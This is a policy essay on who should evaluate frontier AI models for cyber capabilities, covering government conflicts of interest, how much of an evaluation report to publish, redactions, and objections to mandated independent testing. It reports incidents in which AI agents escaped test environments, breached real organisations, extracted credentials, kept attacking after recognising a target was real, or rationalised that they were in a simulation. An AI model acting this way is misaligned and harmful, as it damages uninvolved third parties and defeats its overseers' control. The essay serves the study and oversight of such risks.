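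This worry has a precedent in the NSA, which is widely believed to have spent years exploiting a flaw in Windows without telling Microsoft. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published the attack tool, and the following month somebody used it to spread WannaCry, which locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. They might have had years to do so if Microsoft had known about the flaw earlier.

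The NSA has also damaged a civilian standard. In 2006 NIST approved several methods of generating the random numbers that encryption relies on. One came from the NSA, and cryptographers soon showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret key for predicting the output. Leaked documents in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted this weakness deliberately. NIST advised people to stop using the method and later withdrew it. In 2014 outside reviewers told NIST that it could seek the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess and reject it. CAISI, with $10 million and no permanent director, may find it difficult to do that in its own work with the NSA.

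The NSA would want accurate private measurements of a model's danger, because an exaggerated score would mislead its own operators. But it might understate that danger in public to keep a useful product on sale, or overstate it so that fewer adversaries got access. The published classification could therefore be misleading even if the testing was excellent.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their agreements with the government restrict other work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the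 final decision.

The proposal would help with technical errors, and such centres could probably start sooner than a new organisation. It would do less to address the NSA's own interest. The defence department would designate the centres and already funds much of their work, so the centres, though independent of the developer, would depend on its customer. A centre sponsored by another part of government would be a better check.

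### Approving what the government has bought or built

Governments increasingly buy the models they test. In July 2025 the US defence department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the government to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An official who has told thousands of staff to rely on a model has a reason to avoid learning that it is unsafe.

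A buyer may also turn against a supplier. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the defence department responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Emil Michael, who led the department's side of the dispute, now helps run the Super Intelligence Force. If the government reported that Anthropic's next model was dangerously good at cyberattacks, the company could reasonably wonder whether the dispute had influenced the finding. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so such a finding can have serious consequences even without a licensing law.

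An agency that builds a system for its own use has the most direct conflict. The Energy Department was in this position at its weapons plants, which the NRC did not regulate. In June 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, which made plutonium parts for bombs. The company that ran the plant later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in the case brought by these investigators from outside the department.

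Congress had by then created a separate board to oversee safety at these plants. Its experts can enter the sites and see classified material. The board can't order the department to change anything, but it publishes recommendations, and the energy secretary has to accept or reject them publicly. A similar board could examine cyber models that the NSA or the military build or adapt. It could tell Congress that an agency had skipped a test, or had started using a model after a bad result, without publishing what the models can attack.

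### What governments can offer that others can't

Governments know things about attackers that nobody else does, and developers can't get this knowledge by hiring better engineers. An evaluator needs to decide which targets matter and which skills a hostile group lacks, and AISI points out that this often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors. If a model is unusually good at attacking one obscure industrial controller, a private evaluator might give this little weight, while an agency that has watched a foreign government search for that skill would treat it as urgent.

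Defenders of government testing add that officials have no financial stake in the result, which is true of most officials personally. Their pay doesn't depend on a model's release, and ethics rules can bar them from owning shares in the developer, as the NRC's rules do for nuclear companies. But the government itself could become a shareholder. In 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10% in Intel, a chipmaker it wanted to support. If it did the same with an AI developer, all its evaluators would work for one of that developer's investors.

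Governments also have long experience keeping secrets. They can vet staff, isolate networks and prosecute leaks, which matters when evaluators have a model with its cyber filters removed. Their record isn't perfect, as the theft of the Windows tool showed, and the Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding model details and threat data would themselves attract attackers. A developer may still have more reason to trust AISI with an unfiltered model than to trust a small nonprofit.

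These advantages mainly support the quality of a test and are weaker reasons for the public to accept the government's account of it. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST's earlier agreements gave it access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. A government can use classified knowledge to choose the tests and still let someone without an offensive mission check the unclassified part.

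### Should whoever licenses evaluators also evaluate?

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body that licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are outside checkers of AI systems, should not run evaluations itself. Two federal proposals would give the licensing power to CAISI or the Commerce Department, and CAISI already tests models. An agency with both jobs would be licensing its own competitors. It might prefer evaluators who use its methods, or be slow to renew the licence of one that found something the agency had missed.

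Combining the jobs has a practical advantage, because people who run tests are better at recognising a bad one. The FAA struggled to supervise Boeing partly because it had too few engineers, and a licensing office that never tested a model might check little besides paperwork. Agencies can also combine related roles without much trouble. The US road safety agency sets standards for cars, crash-tests them and publishes the results. But it doesn't license rival crash-test laboratories, and anyone can buy the same car and repeat the test.

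Kalkar and colleagues try to keep the licensing body competent without making it an evaluator. It would examine randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints. It could order an evaluator to repeat an analysis, and a panel of other licensed evaluators would review contested findings. The Gujarat experiment gives some support to this design, since college staff, not the regulator, did the backchecks. The body could also be outside government, which would free it from civil service pay limits and changes of administration, although the industry might find a private body easier to influence.

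The separation seems right for licensing in particular. CAISI's experience with models and access to classified information are more useful in testing than in reviewing applications, so it makes more sense to have another body issue licences than to take testing away from CAISI. The NSA and similar agencies should be able to keep testing for their own purposes, provided that a licence doesn't depend on agreeing with them.

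Two offices under the same boss would not be enough. A commerce secretary who appointed the heads of both CAISI and the licensing office, and who also wanted American models to sell abroad, could pressure both. The AEC tried this kind of separation in 1961, when it gave its regulatory staff their own director, apart from the staff who developed and promoted reactors. Both groups still answered to the same commissioners, and Congress abolished the commission 13 years later.

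## How much of a cyber evaluation should be made public?

Government agencies with classified knowledge and private firms with paying clients both have to decide how much to publish about the models they test. A full report could give attackers a working method, but if only the verdict is public, readers have to trust an evaluator who may have a conflict of interest.

### The case for publication

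One argument for publication is that it lets outsiders check the method. Irregular sorted the challenges in its suite of real software and hardware by predicted difficulty and published the results for each level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15% of the Medium challenges and 17% of the Hard ones, while Astra solved 30% and 39%. Both models did better on the Hard challenges, so the labels may be a poor guide to how difficult the challenges are for models. OpenAI's system card gives only the total and the result for the hardest level, so someone who read only the card couldn't have noticed this pattern.

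Outsiders can't repeat the test because the challenges are private. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't create justified trust, since many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Publication probably exposes crude faults in a test better than subtle ones.

Supporters of publication also say it helps defenders prepare. AISI ended its post on Mythos Preview by advising organisations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs. Organisations should have been doing this already, but a security manager asking for a larger budget can now point to a model that takes over a simulated company network. More specific findings are more useful. After AISI tested whether Astra would attack open-source projects, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explained the results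 to the projects' maintainers. Socket sells protection against these attacks, so it benefits when maintainers are alarmed, but few of them could have run the test themselves.

A third argument for publication is that evaluators who slant their results risk being exposed. This argument holds only if someone else can contradict them, as the second measurements did in Gujarat. For an unreleased model, the developer and one evaluator may be the only people with the logs. Readers know that OpenAI and Irregular reported different results on hardened targets because both sets of findings are public. If only one of them had tested Astra, publication would have put much less pressure on that tester to report accurately.

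Finally, publishing detailed results helps customers, investors and insurers judge a model's risks. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which monitors raised 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. But according to Socket, Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, and in one case it extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages. A company with many poorly protected passwords would want to know this before concluding from the totals that Astra is about twice as safe to use on its network.

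### The case against

The most serious objection to publication is that a report may reveal weaknesses that nobody has fixed. During Irregular's tests, Astra found a flaw in what was then the latest release of a widely used open-source database. The flaw let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Publishing the details immediately would have endangered everyone who used that database. This is a conclusive reason to withhold the details, but only until users have had a chance to install a fix.

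A report may also show how to get more out of a model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that detailed documentation of safeguards could help people get round them. A developer that learns of a particular jailbreak (a prompt or technique that defeats a model's safeguards) can block it. But a better way of dividing an attack among several AI agents might also work on other companies' models, including those that can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. Evaluators may need to keep such methods confidential for longer than the details of a software flaw.

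Opponents also worry that publishing a high score will attract attackers to a model. This is a weak argument for hiding the overall results of a released model, since attackers can try it themselves and its developer is usually advertising it anyway. More detailed results might help attackers more. OpenAI's card includes Irregular's estimate that a successful solution costs about a third as much with Astra as with Sol. An attacker could use that estimate to plan a budget, but a defender could use it to estimate how many more attacks to expect, so withholding it might not make anyone safer.

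Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to withhold training methods than success rates. A rival could learn something from a description of how the developer trained the model, but almost nothing from a success rate, which it could measure for itself after release. The Frontier Model Forum points out, however, that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test exactly without seeing a company's proprietary techniques or infrastructure.

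The last objection is that developers will allow fewer tests if they expect the results to embarrass them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes developers restricting access because of security concerns, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. The paper, from a project supported by Google, lists seven kinds of security risk, including model theft, stolen credentials and accidental exposure. These risks arise mainly from giving outsiders access, so they are reasons to secure the test, not to withhold its results.

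Avoiding embarrassment is another reason for developers to keep results private. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers may be more willing to host evaluators if less becomes public. That seems likely when access is voluntary, though nobody has measured how many tests more disclosure would prevent. Giving evaluators a legal right of access would remove most of this problem.

None of these objections justifies withholding a whole report. The sensible approach is to sort its contents by who could misuse each part and for how long.

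### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers already delay publishing the details of software flaws, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and says when they intend to publish. The maker releases a fix, users install it, and the finder then explains the flaw in public. Without a deadline, a maker could leave the flaw unrepaired for years while attackers discovered it independently.

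The time limits vary. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker does so in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. The maker gets only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not there is a fix.

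Suppose a researcher following Project Zero's rules reports a flaw on 3 March. The maker has until 1 June to release a fix. If it does so on 20 April, the researcher publishes the details on 20 May.

In 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which company and product it affected and when the deadline would expire. The announcements contain no technical details, so they give attackers very little, but everyone else learns that a problem exists and that the company knows about it.

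AI models could make these time limits less effective, because a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, where the model can see the fix for each flaw, though it may have relied partly on memory. If attackers can exploit flaws this way within hours of a fix appearing, withholding the researcher's explanation for another 30 days protects fewer people than it used to, and it becomes more important to install fixes quickly.

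Disclosure rules also fit some findings about AI better than others. Nobody can patch a model's ability to take over a network the way they would patch a software flaw, so an evaluator who waited for a fix before publishing the model's success rate might never publish it. It makes more sense to publish on the day the model is released. A jailbreak is more like a software flaw, but it is less clear whom to tell about it. Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology policy blog, describes a 2024 workshop at which Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that people who test software by trying to break in have rules about whom to tell and when. He had no such rules for AI models, where a weakness may affect both the developer and every company that has built a product on the model. At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a version of coordinated disclosure for AI flaws,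 with its own adjudication process.

### A specimen report

Suppose a security firm has tested an invented model called Osprey before its release. It could divide its findings as follows.

| Item | Entry | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | A commercial security firm, which the developer chose | Public |
| Ties | Flat fee of $600,000, or 12% of the firm's yearly revenue; one tester left the developer two years ago and holds no shares | Public |
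| Days | 15 business days, from 22 February to 12 March; the firm had asked for 25 | Public |
| Access | Remote access to the version of 19 February, which differs from the released version | Public |
| Safeguards | 40 runs with the cyber filters off and 40 with them on | Public |
| Success rates | Took over a simulated network in 14 of 40 runs with filters off and 1 of 40 with them on; up to 50 million tokens per run | Public |
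| Human comparison | Three professional penetration testers took between 14 and 23 hours | Public |
| Limits | No active defenders; results were still improving at the token limit | Public |
| Redactions | Two passages, one of which affects a conclusion | Public |
| Particular targets | Unusual success against one make of industrial controller | Government and the controller's maker |
| Method | Tools and instructions that raised the success rate from 5 to 14 runs in 40 | Government |
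| New flaws | Technical details of three flaws, which the firm reported to the makers on 3 March | The makers at first; the public after repair |

The entry on safeguards changes how readers interpret the success rates. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, criticises developers who publish results only for models with safeguards in place. A report that gave only the 1 in 40 figure would make Osprey look almost harmless, but if somebody found a reliable jailbreak, attackers would have something closer to the model that succeeded in 14 runs. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because with only 40 runs the true rate with filters on could plausibly be as high as 13%.

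*STREAM (ChemBio)* also notes that some reports claim a model scored above the human average without saying how expert the humans were. Osprey's report says the people it compared the model with were professionals.

Publishing the finding about the controller would show attackers which factories and power stations to target. In the public version, the firm should still say that it found something it cannot describe and give the date it told the government. Otherwise, an agency that wanted to use the weakness itself could keep quiet, and nobody else would know to ask about it. If the firm also tells the controller's maker, repairs don't depend on the agency.

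The public version can also report that better tools nearly tripled the success rate without describing the tools. Readers then know that a less determined tester would have made the model look much safer. Other licensed or trusted evaluators would need the method, under a promise of confidentiality, to produce comparable results for other models.

Only the three flaws have a repair deadline, which is 1 June. Until then, the public version states how many there are and when the repairs are due. If a maker misses the deadline, the firm could name the product and explain how users can protect themselves, but still withhold the attack code. This would be more cautious than Project Zero's usual practice. It might suit industrial equipment, whose owners can rarely shut it down at short notice to install an update.

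### What evaluators and developers publish now

AISI's post on Mythos Preview, Irregular's post on Astra and OpenAI's account of Irregular's work all fall short of the specimen, but in different ways.

| Item | AISI on Mythos Preview | Irregular on Astra | OpenAI's card on Irregular's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees and other ties | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Days of testing | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
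| Cyber filters on or off | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Number of runs and token budget | Both stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Results by difficulty | Stated | Stated | Only for the hardest level |
| Limits of the test | Explained at some length | Some stated | Some stated |
| Material withheld | Not stated | Says it omits technical details of flaws | Says disclosure of flaws is under way |

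AISI gives the most useful technical information. Its charts show how far each model got as it used more tokens, and the captions give the number of runs behind each line. AISI doesn't disclose in the post what it left out or whether Anthropic saw a draft. It has also published bad news about its own work, in an incident report on agents that left a simulation. The report attributes 17 of the agents' 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5 and two to Sol, which was running with its cyber filters off.

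Even good reporting can leave discrepancies unexplained. AISI's first post reported a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on expert tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a later comparison in which Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. Some accounts also give GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones as 2 out of 10, while others give 3 out of 10. AISI may have changed the set of tasks or run more attempts. Publishing the date, model version and task list with every figure would let readers work out which.

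Irregular thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing and says the depth of the evaluation reflects that commitment, but doesn't say how many days or staff were involved. OpenAI's card doesn't include these figures either. Yet in the same card, OpenAI says which versions of Astra it gave SecureBio for biology tests and that the filters were off for the capability tests. OpenAI could presumably have given the same details about Irregular's tests without helping an attacker.

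The card gives even less detail about tests of Astra's safeguards. OpenAI reports that four private organisations tried to jailbreak the model and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. It doesn't name them or say how long they tried, so readers can't tell how strongly this result supports the safeguards. OpenAI's own searches did find new techniques that got the model to help develop attacks, and the company says it added protections against them.

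### What the law requires developers to publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can be penalized for false or misleading statements. But the law doesn't require them to publish the evaluator's own report, its fee or the number of days it had to test the model. A few sentences naming Irregular and giving its main results would probably satisfy the requirement to describe outside involvement.

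New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It was amended earlier this year, and its publication requirements now closely follow California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, whereas California normally allows 15 days. These reports go to officials, so the public may not see them. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that likewise requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

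The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter sends the AI Office a detailed report on each of its most capable models, including any available reports from outside evaluators. It publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and it can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

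The Code therefore requires developers to tell officials more than California's law does, but arguably to tell the public less. Neither the Code nor the California and New York laws would require a developer to publish most of the specimen's entries on ties, days and access.

### Keeping redactions from hiding bad results

Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of disclosure: nothing, a statement that an assessment took place, a summary, and a detailed report with the evidence behind its conclusions. A bare statement can do harm if people assume the model passed because an outsider examined it. A summary is quicker to prepare than a detailed report, but the evaluator and developer may disagree over what to include. Charnock and colleagues give the example of pressure to leave out a near miss because nobody was hurt, even though it revealed an important weakness.

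They also discuss an exit clause, which would let the developer block the findings as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. This might persuade a reluctant developer to take part. With such a clause, a careful reader would treat a missing report as a warning. Suppose half of all assessments turn out badly, and developers block 80% of the bad reports and 10% of the good ones. About 89% of the blocked reports would then be bad. Readers can draw this inference only if they know the assessment happened, so the evaluator should announce it at the start.

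Redaction is harder to spot than a missing report. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo already rules out removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed the same limit. He would allow redactions for security, legal privilege, other parties' confidential information and commercial sensitivity. The last reason could permit the very removals the limit is meant to prevent, since bad results are commercially sensitive. A narrower rule would allow commercial redactions only where a rival could use the information to build a better product. This would cover details of a training method but not a finding that might put off customers.

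The developer should also be required to keep redactions to a minimum. For example, if a sentence explains how a filter failed, the evaluator can remove the technique but still report that the filter failed in 6 of 40 attempts. Each redaction should be marked in the text, with the reason for it and a note on whether it affects the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR did not mark every omission individually in its report on several developers' internal models, although it could publish the report without the companies' approval. A deadline would also help, so that the evaluator could publish if the developer hasn't asked for a redaction within, say, 15 business days.

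An evaluator that needs the developer's goodwill may still agree too easily that a redaction doesn't matter, so someone else has to be able to compare the redacted report with the full one. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. California's law already requires a developer that redacts its published documents to describe what it removed and why, as far as security allows, and to keep the unredacted information for five years. Applying the same rule to outside evaluations would let an investigator check, after an attack, whether the developer knew about the weakness and removed it from the report.

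## What speaks against requiring independent evaluation?

One objection to requiring independent evaluation is the shortage of independent experts that Brundage and colleagues warn about. Lawmakers can't ensure that there will be enough experienced evaluators by the time a requirement takes effect. If evaluations are weak as a result, rules on redaction won't fix them.

### Insiders may find more

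The people best at drawing out a model's abilities mostly work for its developer, so independent evaluators may underrate the danger. Astra is a possible example, because OpenAI's own experts reported more success against hardened targets than Irregular, an outside evaluator, did. If the law had made Irregular's result the official one, Astra would have looked safer than OpenAI believed it was.

Part of this gap comes from developers limiting what outsiders can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators can often only send a model queries and read its answers. Seeing the probability the model gives to each possible next word can let evaluators measure its abilities more precisely, and inspecting its internal activity can reveal dangerous abilities that queries miss. Outsiders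 are also short of time; Apollo Research and AISI, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A law could give outside evaluators better access and more time, but not the experience of staff who work with the model every day. Replacing the developer's own evaluation with an outside one would therefore be a mistake. The law could require both and base decisions on whichever finds more danger, because an attack that one team completes with the model is evidence of its capability even if the other team fails.

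Suppose a developer's team has an 80% chance of finding a dangerous capability and an outside team has a 50% chance. Relying on the outside team alone would lower the chance from 80% to 50%. Using both teams and accepting a finding from either would raise it to 90% if their misses are independent, and would never lower it below 80%. But these gains depend on the developer testing as hard as before, and a company that expects outsiders to do the work may be tempted to test less.

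Requiring independent evaluation would not end the shortage of evaluators. If a law covered every new model from the first day, evaluators would have to rush the work or give it to beginners. Starting with the few most capable models would be more realistic.

### Outside access and theft

A thief who stole a model with strong cyber skills could use it without any of the developer's safeguards. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, rated how much each type of access would help with each type of security breach. A high rating means the access is a main route to the breach, a medium rating means it makes the breach considerably easier, and a low rating means it helps only indirectly. The table gives some of their ratings. The model weights in the second row are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of them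 and enough computing power can run the model.

| What the evaluator can do or see | Theft of the model | Bypassing of safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries and read answers | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Read the model's internals, including weights | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
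| See training data | Not rated | Low | High | Medium |
| See evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | High | Medium |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Every type of access carries some risk. Even queries carry a medium risk of theft, because someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train an imitation on them. The matrix also shows that security conflicts with good testing, since the deep access that would help evaluators find hidden abilities would also help a thief.

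The ratings are based on published research and the judgement of experts at three workshops. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, and they don't show how often breaches happen. The closest real case Hurel and colleagues cite is from February 2023, when Meta gave approved outside researchers an early language model, LLaMA, and the full model ended up on a public file-sharing network. Meta had let copies of the weights leave its control, which an ordinary cyber evaluation doesn't require. They also cite a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing AI trade secrets, but developers already run a similar risk with their own staff.

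Several precautions would reduce the danger. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators use selected tools through an interface. Evaluators can log in with hardware keys, and their accounts can be set to expire. An attacker used a key stolen from METR for three weeks, and a seven-day expiry would have limited the loss. Some methods for deeper access need more work. Charnock and colleagues say that tools for examining a model without exposing its secrets are still too slow for very large computations. They also point out that an evaluator who reviews several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

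The theft objection applies to any outside access. A firm that the developer pays and a nonprofit that it doesn't pay need the same access to run the same test. Requiring independence would add to the risk mainly by increasing the number of evaluators or bringing in ones with weaker security. If each evaluator had a 2% chance per year of losing control of its credentials, a developer that worked with ten would face about an 18% chance per year of at least one such loss. This is a good argument for using a few evaluators with strong security, but buildings, vetting and secure computers cost money, so strict security requirements could exclude the small nonprofits that have the fewest financial ties.

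### Tests that reached real organisations

An evaluation can also harm people with no connection to the developer. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs for signs that its own models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

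All six runs used a test environment from Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The most serious harm came from four runs with Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched the address of a real website, and the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model recognised that the system was real and carried on.

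In another run, harmful software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real systems. In the remaining run, an internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. No one noticed the earliest incidents for about three months. Anthropic thinks either company could have caught the problem by checking the environment's connections beforehand or watching the logs during the tests. It planned to have METR review the incidents.

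Meta disclosed a similar breach on 5 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular said it was the same test environment problem that Anthropic had described. According to The Information, Meta's model changed the other company's internal system.

Google's Gemini got into protected systems at three companies in May, during a test that Irregular ran. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Irregular attributed this to human error over the fictional company's name and to internet access it had unintentionally left on. Google said Gemini stopped each time it identified the company as real, and that no damage resulted. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* adds that Irregular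 told Google at the end of July, but Google disclosed the incidents only in September, after The Wall Street Journal contacted it. Google had not thought they required public disclosure.

Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* blames Irregular for OpenAI's escape as well, probably wrongly. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, a Reuters report, distinguishes OpenAI's case from the configuration errors because OpenAI's agent reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic draws the same distinction.

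Developers' own testing has done at least as much damage as testing by outside evaluators. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and, in May, broke into RubyGems, a community-run service for sharing software. California's attorney general says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these self-reported cases are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Nobody has published enough figures to compare the accident rates of developers and outside evaluators.

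Splitting the work between two organisations does create a danger. Anthropic wrote the instructions and Irregular supplied the environment, and neither knew that the instructions contradicted the environment. Irregular also worked for several developers, so its mistakes spread further than a single developer's would have. But Irregular is a commercial firm that was working with the developers, so its evaluations can't show that evaluators without such ties are more dangerous. AISI, which doesn't depend on developers' fees, has also had agents act against real targets.

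A legal requirement for independent evaluation would add many runs of powerful models without their usual safeguards, and each run is another chance for an accident. The obvious remedy is to hold every tester, including the developer, to the same containment rules, but some risk would remain. On the other hand, an independent evaluator with a duty to report accidents might have told the public about Gemini sooner.

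### Delay, cost and the defenders who have to wait

In an essay that the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argue that spreading AI's power widely lets more people help build society's defences against the disruption it causes. Their case for broad release could also support an objection to requiring independent evaluation. While an evaluation delays a model's release, hospitals and software makers can't use the model to find their own weaknesses, and attackers may already have something similar.

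Altman and Pachocki compare AI with cars, which society made safer by improving roads and enforcing seat belt and traffic laws. The comparison is weak support for the case against requiring independent evaluation, because governments also set safety standards for cars and crash-test them.

The delay could also be fairly short. Suppose an evaluator had started testing Astra on 10 August, the first working day after OpenAI's warning, and taken 20 business days. If OpenAI had then spent two weeks acting on the findings, it would have released the model about two weeks later than it did. Vetted defenders could have used the model in the meantime.

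Cost is a better reason to worry about smaller companies. A $600,000 evaluation would take 3% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $20 million, but only 0.003% for one that earns $20 billion. Charnock and colleagues add that longer evaluations take up employees' time and can interfere with a release schedule. Some developers have nobody with the experience or time to set up secure access for outside evaluators. Standard terms would reduce the negotiation needed, and each company could appoint one person to coordinate the work.

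A law could exempt small companies, as California's disclosure law partly does, but a small company can release a dangerous model, particularly if it builds on somebody else's. Exempting models whose weights anyone can download would be riskier still, because nobody can recall the copies. The Trump administration has told developers that its voluntary testing won't cover such models, according to The Straits Times. It would be safer to base an exemption on what a model can do than on the developer's size, although somebody would have to run a basic test to determine which models qualify.

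### Certificates that reassure too much

AISI took the view early on that the science was too young to certify models as safe. This is a serious objection to any law under which a model passes or fails, because customers of a model that passes may drop precautions they would otherwise have taken.

An evaluation can make people safer or less safe, depending on what they would have done without it. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and an evaluation detects 12 of them without raising any false alarms. The other 88 models, including eight dangerous ones, get a clean report. If customers now trust those 88 but would otherwise have been careful with all 100, the evaluation has exposed them to eight dangerous models. If they would otherwise have trusted all 100, it has protected them from 12.

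The incidents at Anthropic are another reason not to trust certificates too much. Early in its run, Mythos 5 recognised that its actions would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026. A model whose conduct depends on such a belief may behave well in one environment and badly in another that looks almost the same. The internal research model, the newest of the three, was the only one that stopped, but Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled incidents.

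The immaturity of evaluation science is a better argument against certificates than against independent testing. The law could require an evaluation and a public account of its limits without requiring a certificate. A developer could then say that an evaluator saw no completed attacks in 50 attempts on an undefended network, but not that its model had "passed". Some customers would still read this as a pass, but they can already make the same mistake with the developer's own results.

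### Evaluators with causes of their own

An evaluator that takes no money from developers may depend instead on donors, who are probably more worried about AI than most people. An alarming result attracts more press attention than an unremarkable one and may help win the next grant. If the law made evaluations compulsory, evaluators would also gain from a longer list of required tests and would want to please whoever renewed their licences.

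Bak-Coleman worries about donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator might feel pressure from such donors to avoid hurting a company's value and from others to sound the alarm.

People who write about the requirement also have interests in it, including some of Brundage's co-authors. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, took part in the RUSI study, which Google supported. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but a reader who gives OpenAI's views less weight because of its interest should give the evaluators' views somewhat less weight too.

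Nobody has measured how much evaluators' own interests affect cyber evaluations. The worry about future invitations that METR describes in its Hugging Face report would discourage it from exaggerating risks. An evaluator who wants to exaggerate would also struggle to invent a completed attack if the developer holds the logs. It would be easier to test only weak targets and describe the successes as if they applied to strong ones. The developer should therefore have the right to publish a reply, and a second evaluator with different funders should sometimes repeat the work.

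This objection can't justify leaving evaluation to developers, whose interests are larger and more direct. But it counts against a law that treats evaluators as independent just because they take no money from developers. Such a law should also make evaluators name their main donors and say what stakes those donors hold.

### Letting courts punish the harm

A government could let developers decide how to test their models and hold them liable for damage their models cause. Developers would then have a reason to seek strict evaluators on their own, and the government would not have to decide who counts as independent.

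California is trying something like this. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), the suit accuses the company of deficient safety procedures, misleading statements and testing, without oversight, a product it knew to be dangerous. Bonta's office called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's flawed test environment.

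The suit claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it threatens a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The state wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant.

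OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). IBTimes UK notes that no court has ruled on either claim.

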